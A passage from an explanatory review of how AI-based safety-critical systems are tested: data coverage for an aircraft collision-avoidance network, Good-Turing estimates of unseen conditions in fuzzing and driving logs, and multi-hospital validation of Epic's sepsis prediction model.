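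Their main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *P* is the share of cases that the target puts in a bin and *Q* is the share of the data in it, then

*D* = Σ *P* ln(*P*/*Q*),

where the sum runs over all bins. It is zero when the shares match everywhere, and it grows fastest where the target expects cases that the data lack. With a target of 50% in each of two bins and data split 90% to 10%, *D* is 0.51. Stefani and colleagues call anything below 0.05 excellent and anything from 0.5 upwards a failure. They chose these thresholds themselves, since EASA sets none.

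| Input | Assumed target | Bins with data | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | normal | 89.65% | 1.04 |
| Vertical: own vertical rate | normal | 64.35% | 1.55 |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | uniform | 100% | 0.0002 |
| Horizontal: distance | uniform | 100% | 0.02 |
| Horizontal: bearing | uniform | 99.41% | 1.12 |
| Horizontal: relative heading | uniform | 95.29% | 1.16 |
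| Horizontal: intruder's speed | uniform | 100% | 0.04 |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | uniform | 100% | 0.002 |

Four of the eight inputs meet the study's criterion, which requires data in every bin and a good match to the target distribution. The test was easy for the two time inputs because the team chose a target of equal numbers of moments at each time before closest approach, and a simulator that records an encounter at regular intervals produces roughly that.

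The altitude result shows how far coverage and representativeness can differ. The data reached about 90% of the altitude bins, but most of the data lay within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, while the target was spread across 2,800 feet in either direction. The target may have been too broad, since Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters probably also cluster at small altitude differences. A high divergence shows that the data and the target differ, but not which of them is unrealistic.

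EASA's guidance suggests the chi-squared test for such comparisons. On these data it rejected even the time to closest approach, which was an excellent match. The test is designed to detect differences larger than chance would produce, and with enough data it will detect differences too small to matter. It also assumes independent observations, but successive moments of one simulated flight are not independent.

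Stefani and colleagues replaced the divergence with Cramér's V, the square root of the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of observations. Altitude had failed on the divergence, but its V of 0.17 counted as "good". That rating is hard to accept. By the study's formula, a V of 0.17 means that the share of data in any part of the range differs from the target by at most about 8 percentage points, which cannot be true when the data are bunched within 500 feet and the target is spread over the whole range. The study's discussion also mentions dividing by the degrees of freedom (the number of bins minus one), which would make V about ten times smaller. If the calculation did this, the corrected value for altitude is about 1.7, far above the study's failure threshold of 0.4, and altitude fails on both measures.

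Checking one input at a time also cannot show how inputs combine, whichever measure is used. Suppose the intruder is above in half of real encounters, and the pilot's own aircraft is climbing in half of real encounters. A test set could match both figures using only two situations: the intruder above while the aircraft descends, and the intruder below while it climbs. The aircraft are moving apart in both, so the test set would contain no dangerous encounters. Stefani and colleagues leave such combinations to the completeness study, which checks whether each one occurs but not how often.

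Together, the two studies make EASA's demand measurable. Developers can first compare the proportions, then fill in the missing combinations, and repeat until both are satisfactory. The data used in the studies would not meet the demand for either proportions or combinations.

### The operating domain as a probability distribution

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes modelling how often whole combinations of operating conditions occur. It illustrates the need with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The developer has promised 90% accuracy in Germany. Measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% if those numbers are swapped. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is about 90.7%.

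Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs correctly. But weighting adds no data, so the first tester's result for dogs would still rest on 100 images, with a standard error of 3.6 points. Wiesbrock objects to combinatorial testing for the same reason he objects to the two testers. It selects combinations without regard to how often they occur, so the share of tests passed is not an estimate of performance in use.

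His method, which he applies to driverless trains, starts with a structured list of the things that can occur in the domain and their properties. Engineers divide each property into classes, such as light and heavy rain, and enter how often each class occurs, using sources such as weather records. They then describe how properties depend on each other. For instance, snow does not fall in hot weather, and high-speed lines have gentler curves than urban ones. An algorithm finds a joint distribution that fits the frequencies and follows these rules as closely as possible. Testers draw random cases from this distribution and turn them into simulated scenes.

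Random cases make it possible to calculate in advance when testing can stop. Let *p*₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and *p* the rate the developer expects, which Wiesbrock sets at half of *p*₀. The number of tests is

*n* ≥ (*z*₁₋α √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₁₋β √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p* − *p*₀)².

Here α is the chance of rejecting a system that is as good as expected, and β is the chance of accepting one that fails at the rate *p*₀. The *z* values, from the normal distribution, are 0.84 for a 20% chance and 1.64 for a 5% chance. With an acceptable rate of 1 in 1,000, an α of 20% and a β of 5%, the formula gives about 20,000 tests. The zero-failure bound needs only 3,000, but a system that fails once in 2,000 uses has only a 22% chance of getting through those without a failure. The same system can fail about ten times in the longer test and still pass.

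For low failure rates, with the same α and β, the number of tests needed is about 20 divided by the acceptable rate. Wiesbrock discusses a requirement that a train fail to detect a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases, which would take 2 billion tests to check. He recommends generating the cases in simulation.

As with accelerated driving simulation, the result is only as reliable as the assumed frequencies and the simulated scenes. Wiesbrock reports earlier experiments in which even rough frequencies gave better results than combinatorial selection. The full method has yet to be tested in detail on a working system.

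Even with a correct distribution, a developer would still need coverage. Wiesbrock imagines a train system that misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. With equal numbers of both, the average is about 1 in 100 million, so the system meets the requirement while failing one group 200 times as often as the other. He would therefore test each group separately. Collision avoidance has a similar problem because aircraft seldom come close to each other, so a random sample of flights would contain hardly any encounters worth testing. A developer can use coverage to search for faults and frequencies to estimate how often they will matter, but one unweighted test set is unlikely to serve both purposes well.

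### Counting neurons

Software engineers also measure coverage inside a program by recording how much of its code their tests execute. According to Kuhn and colleagues, life-critical aviation software must meet a strict criterion of this kind, but the criterion does not fit neural networks. A network runs largely the same code for every input, so a test with one image can execute nearly all of it.

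DeepXplore, a testing tool that Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead measures how many of a network's neurons the tests activate. Neurons are the small units that make up a network, and each outputs a number. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If the tests activate 800 of 1,000 neurons, neuron coverage is 80%. The tool searches for inputs that activate new neurons and also make several networks built for the same task, such as steering a car, give different outputs. Such a difference points to a probable error without anyone having to label the correct answer.

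DeepXplore found many errors, but later experiments cast doubt on whether neuron coverage was the reason. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated test sets designed to increase neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and network predictions biased towards particular classes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that earlier successes probably came from deliberately searching for inputs that fool a network, rather than from high coverage.

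A likely explanation is that a neuron is a poor equivalent of a line of code. A programmer can often trace a fault to one line, but a network's error usually arises from a pattern across many neurons that may each be behaving normally. Researchers have proposed finer measures that record how strongly neurons respond or how groups of them affect each other. Wiesbrock accepts that these measures can point to systematic errors, but says they do not address whether a system is valid for its intended use.

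For the aircraft system, Stefani and colleagues want to supplement their count of inputs by also measuring coverage of the network's internal representations, because the network can represent two very different encounters similarly or two similar ones differently. They also suggest deliberately inserting faults to check whether the tests in each part of the domain would detect them.

### Unlisted conditions and wide bins

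All these measures depend on a list that someone wrote. The completeness study covers three varying inputs, none of which describes a second intruder, a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who reacts late. Its coverage could reach 100% even if the system failed whenever one of these occurred. A list of the conditions around a single car would also have missed Waymo's blackout problem, which depended on how many other cars were sending requests for help. Neuron coverage doesn't need a list of outside conditions, but it counts only the neurons of one network, using a threshold the tester picks.

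Available data can also shape the list. In the horizontal network's domain, Stefani and colleagues set the aircraft's own speed to a constant 865 feet per second because it never varied in their simulations. One of the two studies limits the vertical domain to altitude differences of up to 1,500 feet and times of up to 60 seconds, while the other uses 2,800 feet and 40 seconds. The team explains that it wanted to demonstrate a process and that the exact numbers were secondary. Those numbers would be central for a developer seeking approval, since a narrower domain is easier to cover.

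The width of the bins matters as much as the list. The completeness study's bins for vertical rate are 200 feet per minute wide. Over 30 seconds, vertical rates at opposite ends of one bin produce a 100-foot difference in altitude, which is the study's threshold for a near collision. The same bin could therefore contain both a dangerous encounter and a safe one, and testing either would mark it as covered. Halving the width of the bins for all three inputs would multiply the number of combinations by eight, to about 611,000, while using a single bin for each input would allow one test to give 100% coverage.

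Wiesbrock proposes dividing classes until the system is equally likely to fail anywhere within each one. This is the right aim, but he admits it is hardly achievable in practice. Checking it requires knowing where the system fails, which the testing was supposed to find out. Building the domain from recorded data, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* proposes, can expose gaps in the recorded variables. A condition that nobody recorded or listed will not show up as an empty bin, although the rate at which testing turns up new conditions gives some indication of how many remain.

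## Estimating the conditions not yet seen: driving logs and software fuzzing

A test record holds some evidence about the conditions it lacks. If the last thousand drives brought only familiar situations, new ones are probably rare, but if unfamiliar situations kept turning up until the last day, many more probably remain. The Good-Turing method uses this evidence to estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next context is of a type not seen in testing.

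### Deriving the estimate

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher machine, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. Good published the formula in 1953 in a paper about animal species, and Barakat's *Towards the absence of bugs* applies it to software.

Suppose that every drive belongs to one type, and that type *i* has probability *p*ᵢ. After *n* independent drives, the chance that type *i* has not yet appeared is (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*. The expected missing mass is therefore

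Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*,

where the sum runs over all types, seen and unseen. Nobody knows these probabilities, so nobody can calculate the sum directly. But the number of types seen exactly once, *f*₁, is closely related to it. Type *i* appears exactly once with probability *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1), because it can appear on any of the *n* drives and must be absent from the rest. Adding this up over all types and dividing by *n* gives

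expected value of *f*₁/*n* = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1),

which is the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 drives. One drive makes almost no difference to a long test, so

missing mass ≈ *f*₁/*n*.

If 40 types appear exactly once in 10,000 drives, the next drive has about a 0.4% chance of bringing a new type, so the tester can expect to wait about 250 drives for one. The reasoning is to treat a drive picked at random from the 10,000 as if it were the latest. Its type is new compared with the other 9,999 only if it is one of the 40.

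### Counting paths through a program

Software is a good place to try the estimate, because a computer can run millions of tests and then millions more to check the prediction. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any make it crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts the methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. An input corresponds to a captured animal, and its path through the program's code corresponds to the animal's species.

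Böhme's main example is a week of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated missing mass | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

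The Good-Turing estimate suggests that the search was closer to finished at 24 hours than at 12, which fits the fact that the second 12 hours added only about 150 paths to the 4,944 already found. An engineer who judged progress by the time since the last discovery would have reached the opposite, less believable conclusion that the search was nearly finished at 12 hours and in full swing at 24.

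The number of missing types is harder to estimate than their total probability. Böhme estimates it as about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. This gave an estimated total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392, so the later estimate was too low. Statisticians designed the formula as a lower limit, because a sample holds almost no information about how many extremely rare types exist.

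Böhme then ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs. Campaigns on the same program gave similar estimates of the missing mass, but after 96 hours the estimates for different programs differed by up to four orders of magnitude. Tests of the same length can therefore leave much more behaviour unexplored in one program than in another.

Böhme treats the missing mass as an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a hidden vulnerability. If inputs are independent, the zero-failure bound is usually lower. After 124.8 million inputs without a crash, that bound is about 0.024 in a million, roughly one-thirtieth of the missing mass. The missing mass is more useful for measuring how often an input will reach somewhere in the program that no test has reached, and for predicting how much another day of testing would add.

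### Errors in both directions

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that the estimate can be far too high if one test reveals several new types at once. In their example, the types are small blocks of code, and after 99 tests only four blocks have run exactly once. The hundredth test enters a long, rarely used branch, which raises that number to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives a missing probability of 10.21, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. They instead count the tests that contain at least one block that has run exactly once. There are three, so the estimate becomes 3%.

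They compared both versions on eight programs, with 20 repetitions each. To measure the true value, they ran the same number of inputs again and counted how many reached new code. The standard version's average error was larger than the true value in seven of the eight programs, and 16 times the true value in the worst case. The corrected version's median error was about a fifth as large. For the database program SQLite, the missing mass fell to 1 in 10,000 after five and a half hours. The corrected estimate reached that level about 20 minutes later, while the standard one did not reach it within 24 hours in any repetition.

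These errors waste time but are safe, because they overstate the risk. In the driving example, if the 40 one-off types all occurred on just 25 drives, the chance of something new on the next drive is 0.25% rather than 0.4%.

The error becomes dangerous when the search adapts. Many fuzzers save each input that reaches new code and then try variations on it. Suppose a faulty section of a program runs only if the input contains a particular four-byte code. A random input has one chance in 4.3 billion of containing it, so the section adds almost nothing to the missing mass. Once the fuzzer saves one such input, variations on that input often reach the section. The estimate is then too low because it relies on a long record from before the search improved.

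Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that standard estimators substantially understate the risk in greybox campaigns. Reaching the intended level of safety might take orders of magnitude longer than an engineer who trusted these estimators would expect. One correction counts only the inputs generated since the fuzzer last saved a new one. Another, which Lee and Böhme describe as the more reliable, makes a separate estimate for each saved input and weights it by how often the fuzzer chooses that input.

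Driving tests adapt too, for instance when a developer sends cars back to streets where they had trouble. The missing mass from such a test describes the developer's search, not the chance that a passenger's trip will bring something new. Even without adaptation, a fuzzer's estimate covers only the inputs the fuzzer generates, and an attacker may choose very different ones.

### Has the car met every type of scenario?

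In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) consider when to stop testing, given that testers can always find another type of traffic scenario. They treat this as a version of the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random draws it takes to collect every card in a set.

With 100 equally common types, a given type is still missing after *n* drives with probability 0.99^*n*. The expected number of missing types is 100 × 0.99^*n*, which falls to 0.05 after about 760 drives, so the tester can then be about 95% sure of having met all 100. Real types are not equally common, and the rarest determines how long the test must be. If a type occurs in one drive in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 drives to have a 95% chance of meeting it, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound.

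When some types are more common than others, testers can find the required sample size by simulation. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes a procedure in which a computer draws types at random until every one has appeared, and repeats this many times. The required sample size is the number of draws within which, say, 95% of the repetitions finish.

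*Navigating Dimensionality through State Machines in Automotive System Validation* (2024) explains that the method assumes testers know every type and that each type's probability stays constant. A type missing from the set never comes up in the simulation, so it cannot increase the calculated test length. The calculation helps testers plan how long to drive to encounter every listed type, but the Good-Turing estimate is better evidence about unlisted types.

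### Has the fleet collected enough data?

Meeting a type once reveals little about how it varies. Drivers can brake gently or hard, from high speed or low. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, describe each braking event by a few numbers, estimate how those numbers are distributed, and ask how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth. The expected squared error is approximately

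(*h*⁴/4) × *R* + *c*/(*nh*^*d*),

where *n* is the number of events, *d* is how many numbers describe each one, *h* is how much the method smooths the data, *R* measures how sharply the true distribution bends, and *c* is a constant. More smoothing increases the first term and reduces the second. With the best choice of *h*, the error falls in proportion to *n*^(−4/(4+*d*)). Halving it takes about 2.4 times as much data if one number describes each event, and eight times as much if eight numbers do.

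This gives developers a reason to stop recording ordinary braking. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, because rare extremes contribute very little to the squared error. The method also covers only single activities, such as braking, and de Gelder and colleagues left the problem of missing scenario classes to later work.

In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) propose two types of coverage metric, one for how well the collected scenarios cover the operating domain and one for how well they cover the driving data. They tried both on drone recordings of over 40,000 kilometres of driving at six sites on German motorways, from which they extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a car cutting in.

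One measure of how well the data cover the operating domain counts the scenarios in each category that have each of 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". Coverage is 100% if all 180 combinations of tag and category have at least the required number of examples. The data met a requirement of ten. With a requirement of 100, the published counts give an average of about 97%, even though nine combinations have too few examples and the rarest has only 12.

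One of their measures of data coverage is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. This was about 75%, because in the remaining moments no other vehicle fitted any of the ten descriptions. Adding a single category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would have raised the figure to 100%. Two categories as broad as "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would also have raised it to 100%, but a tester would learn nothing from them.

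Both types of coverage can reach 100% without any pedestrians, because the recordings contain only cars and trucks. De Gelder and colleagues recommend using the metrics to find gaps but do not say what score is high enough. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) still had no reliable way to tell whether their scenarios were comprehensive.

### What the estimate assumes

The missing mass depends on how testers define types. If they sort 10,000 drives only by weather and kind of road, every type may appear hundreds of times, and the estimate is zero. If they also record the exact street and minute, every drive is unique and the estimate is 100%. Neither estimate is wrong, but an estimate is useful for deciding whether to release the system only if the types separate situations that the system handles differently.

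Testers also have to choose what counts as one observation. *What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) divides driving data into half-second snapshots to measure how much practice a learned driving system has had with each kind of scene. It uses 72,480 snapshots from Boston and 179,144 from Singapore. Half-second snapshots are reasonable for that purpose, but Good-Turing would fail on them. A car that enters a roundabout once, for five seconds, produces ten snapshots, so the roundabout does not count as a type seen once.

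The derivation also assumes that the probabilities stay the same. A summer of driving provides an estimate for more summer driving, but that estimate doesn't account for snow, a new kind of scooter or an expansion to another city.

### A small missing mass can hold most of the harm

Even a correct estimate measures only how often new types will appear. Suppose the missing mass is 0.4%, as in the earlier example, and the car injures someone once in a million drives of familiar types and once in a thousand drives of unseen types. In a million drives, the familiar types would cause about one injury and the 4,000 drives of unseen types about four, so 0.4% of the drives would account for about 80% of the injuries.

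The tester could look for evidence of this in the 40 drives whose types appeared only once, since they are the best available guide to unseen types. But at one injury per thousand drives, those 40 would almost certainly include no injuries, and by the zero-failure bound, 40 drives without an injury are compatible with an injury rate as high as about 7%. The missing mass can also overstate the danger, because a system may handle most new types well.

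Koopman (2018) argues that rare surprises could limit what road testing can achieve. He compares two cases in which a car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles, and developers test for a billion miles and fix every fault they find.

| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each type occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Share of types met during the test | nearly all, about ten times each | 1% |
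| Types met exactly once | almost certainly none | about 990 |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | very long, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

The numbers of types met exactly once follow from Koopman's assumptions, though he does not give them himself. They show that Good-Turing can distinguish the two cases. With 990 such types in a billion miles, it predicts a new surprise every 1.01 million miles, the distance Koopman calculates. Developers could therefore recognise a heavy tail (many rare types that together matter a great deal) from their own logs. Knowing this would not shorten the test, since halving the rate of surprises would take about 69 billion miles. Pooling data would help, and de Gelder, in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios*, argues that no single company can collect all the data that scenario-based assessment requires.

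Koopman's second case is hypothetical, and according to Tech Brew (2026), many robotaxi incidents, including those with school buses, involve fairly common situations rather than rare ones. The second case also assumes that each fix eliminates only one type of surprise. If each fix eliminated a group of 100 related types, the same billion miles would eliminate about 63% of all types instead of 1%. Koopman accepts in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help. How far a learned system's fixes generalise is the main uncertainty in the argument.

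Another reply is to learn from near misses. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, suggest that a company could monitor unusual situations closely and respond before a similar one causes a loss. If every type of surprise produced 100 recognisable near misses for each dangerous event, a billion miles would again reveal about 63% of the types. They warn that a company relying on this approach has to account for rare situations that affect many cars at once, because it may have no time to respond between the first case and the rest. The San Francisco blackout was one such situation.

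Testers can also concentrate on dangerous situations. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends this, and accelerated driving simulation already does it. However, testers cannot deliberately test for a type of situation that nobody has imagined.

In his more recent *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026), Koopman considers it impractical to train a car on every rare case and proposes relying on remote assistants for the rest. That moves part of the problem to people, who also make mistakes, and one of his examples is the school-bus incident of January 2026. The car must also detect when it needs help, which is hardest in situations least like its training data.

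## One model in many hospitals: the Epic sepsis model

When a hospital buys a prediction model, almost all the evidence about it comes from elsewhere, as it does for a city where robotaxis are about to arrive. The Epic sepsis model is a good case for studying this problem because hundreds of American hospitals have used it and several have checked how well it works on their own patients.

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and it contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes the record-keeping software that many hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted items from the patient's record,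 including antibiotics. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

### Epic's figures and Michigan's

Evaluations of such models usually start with discrimination, which is how well the scores separate patients who develop the condition from those who don't. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. It is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

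Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should develop sepsis. If a model doubled every predicted risk, its AUROC would stay the same because the ranking of patients would not change, but it would be badly calibrated.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The AUROC was 0.63, and calibration was also poor. With so many cases, the AUROC's margin of error was only 0.01, so chance cannot explain the gap between this result and Epic's.

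At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of those, about 12%, involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67% of all sepsis cases). Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in most of the cases it caught. The remaining 183 patients, one for every 38 flagged stays, did not receive timely antibiotics.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, attributes the gap between the two sides' results to how each defined sepsis and dated its onset, not to errors in Epic's analysis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

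### Scores that follow the doctor

When doctors suspect sepsis, they order blood cultures, a lactate test, fluids or antibiotics, often before the patient meets the formal criteria. A model that uses these orders can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays by calculating the Epic model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

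| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any of those orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model on the same patients could therefore look very good or no better than guessing. The bottom row is closest to what a hospital wants to know, since an alert adds little once the doctor has acted. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of the orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

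Kamran and colleagues conclude that most of the model's apparent accuracy came from scores calculated after doctors had recognised sepsis. That is convincing for the drop from 0.87 to 0.62, but the further drop to 0.47 is harder to interpret. A simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also got worse, from 0.60 to 0.51, so much of the Epic model's further drop may have happened because early predictions are hard and there is less data to base them on. The scoring method may also have contributed, because it used each patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours, which left plenty of time for a high score to occur.

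### When COVID-19 changed the patients

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Between the third week before and the third week after, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

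Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone, but that can explain only part of the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the alert rate would have risen to only 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The rest of the rise must have come from patients who were sicker than before or whom the model scored differently.

The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been as reliable as the old ones. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which Epic's model discriminated about equally well in patients with and without COVID-19. A model can rank patients as well as before while sending far more alerts than the staff can answer. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh says that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many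 alerts. An AUROC would not have revealed this overload, which is the same kind of failure as Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco blackout.

### The second version

The systematic review of Epic's tools combined three studies of the first version, including one with separate results from nine hospitals, and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Heterogeneity, the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance, was 99.7%. Because the samples total 922,754, chance adds so little variation that even modest differences between hospitals would bring this figure close to 100%. Still, the heterogeneity makes 0.65 a poor prediction for any particular hospital.

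Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a single formula, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, all of which had adjusted it to their own patients. For each health system, they found the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

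| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% | Flagged patients who develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. Its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers excluded scores recorded after doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But a hospital could not safely copy another's threshold. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer.

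The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour unless one is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases. Excluding them is reasonable if doctors recognise such early cases without help, but the lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that expects the software to monitor every patient.

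Most alerts were still false. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report a similar burden in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which covers three hospitals near Boston that were running the new version without local adjustment. The model's AUROC was 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when every hourly prediction was judged separately, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

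That 0.62 is well below the 0.75 to 0.85 that the four health systems obtained for individual predictions over 12 hours. Two possible reasons are the lack of local adjustment and the method, since Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy for each hour of the stay and then averaged the results. Nobody has run both methods on both sets of hospitals, so the size of each effect is unknown.

### Why hospitals get different results

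The mix of patients probably matters most. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, cancer patients and people with several illnesses. A septic patient is much harder to tell apart from someone recovering from chemotherapy than from someone with a sprained ankle.

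*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the mix of patients can affect a model's AUROC. The team ran a locally trained second version in nine Massachusetts hospitals without showing anyone its scores. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure was higher largely because 68% of the patients it covered went home from the emergency department. Half of MetroHealth's patients left within about five hours, while the typical stay at Michigan was nearly a day. Some of the gap between MetroHealth's 0.92 and Michigan's 0.82 therefore comes from differences in their patients, and the software might do equally well at both if they treated the same people.

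The AUROC also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues evaluated the same model on the same 198,494 encounters using three standard definitions. The one most common in research identified 5,832 cases and gave an AUROC of 0.89. A definition based on Medicare's quality measure identified 2,366 and gave 0.94, and one for public health surveillance identified 3,881 and gave 0.85. Changing the definition changed the AUROC by nearly as much as moving from Michigan to MetroHealth did.

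Hospitals also differ in what they record and when. An early blood count was missing in 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan but 10% at Emory, a proportion that depends on how quickly staff draw blood and laboratories process it. A model that counts a missing test result as a sign of health may work in a hospital that tests anyone who looks ill but make serious errors in one that is slow to test.

Finally, treatment can change the outcome the model predicts. Suppose 100 patients are heading for sepsis, the model flags 60 of them, and prompt antibiotics prevent it in 20 of those 60. The records will show 80 cases, of which the model flagged 40. Its measured sensitivity will be 50% instead of 60%, and the 20 prevented cases will be counted as false alarms. Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The research definition of sepsis requires a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, so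 an alert that prompts those orders helps the patient meet the definition and makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their 2026 study, but the number of sepsis cases did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect there was small.

### How many cases a local test needs

Because results can differ for so many reasons, a hospital has good cause to run its own test. An older rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients who develop the condition and 100 who don't. In *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model with a binary outcome* (2021), Riley, Debray and colleagues instead base the sample size on how precise the results need to be. They set a target precision for each of several measures, including calibration and the AUROC, calculate the sample size each one needs, and take the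 largest.

The simplest of these measures is the ratio of observed cases to predicted cases, O/E, which is 1 if the model predicts the right total. With *N* patients, of whom a share φ develop sepsis, the standard error (SE) of its logarithm is about √((1 − φ)/(*N*φ)). Rearranging gives

*N* = (1 − φ)/(φ × SE²).

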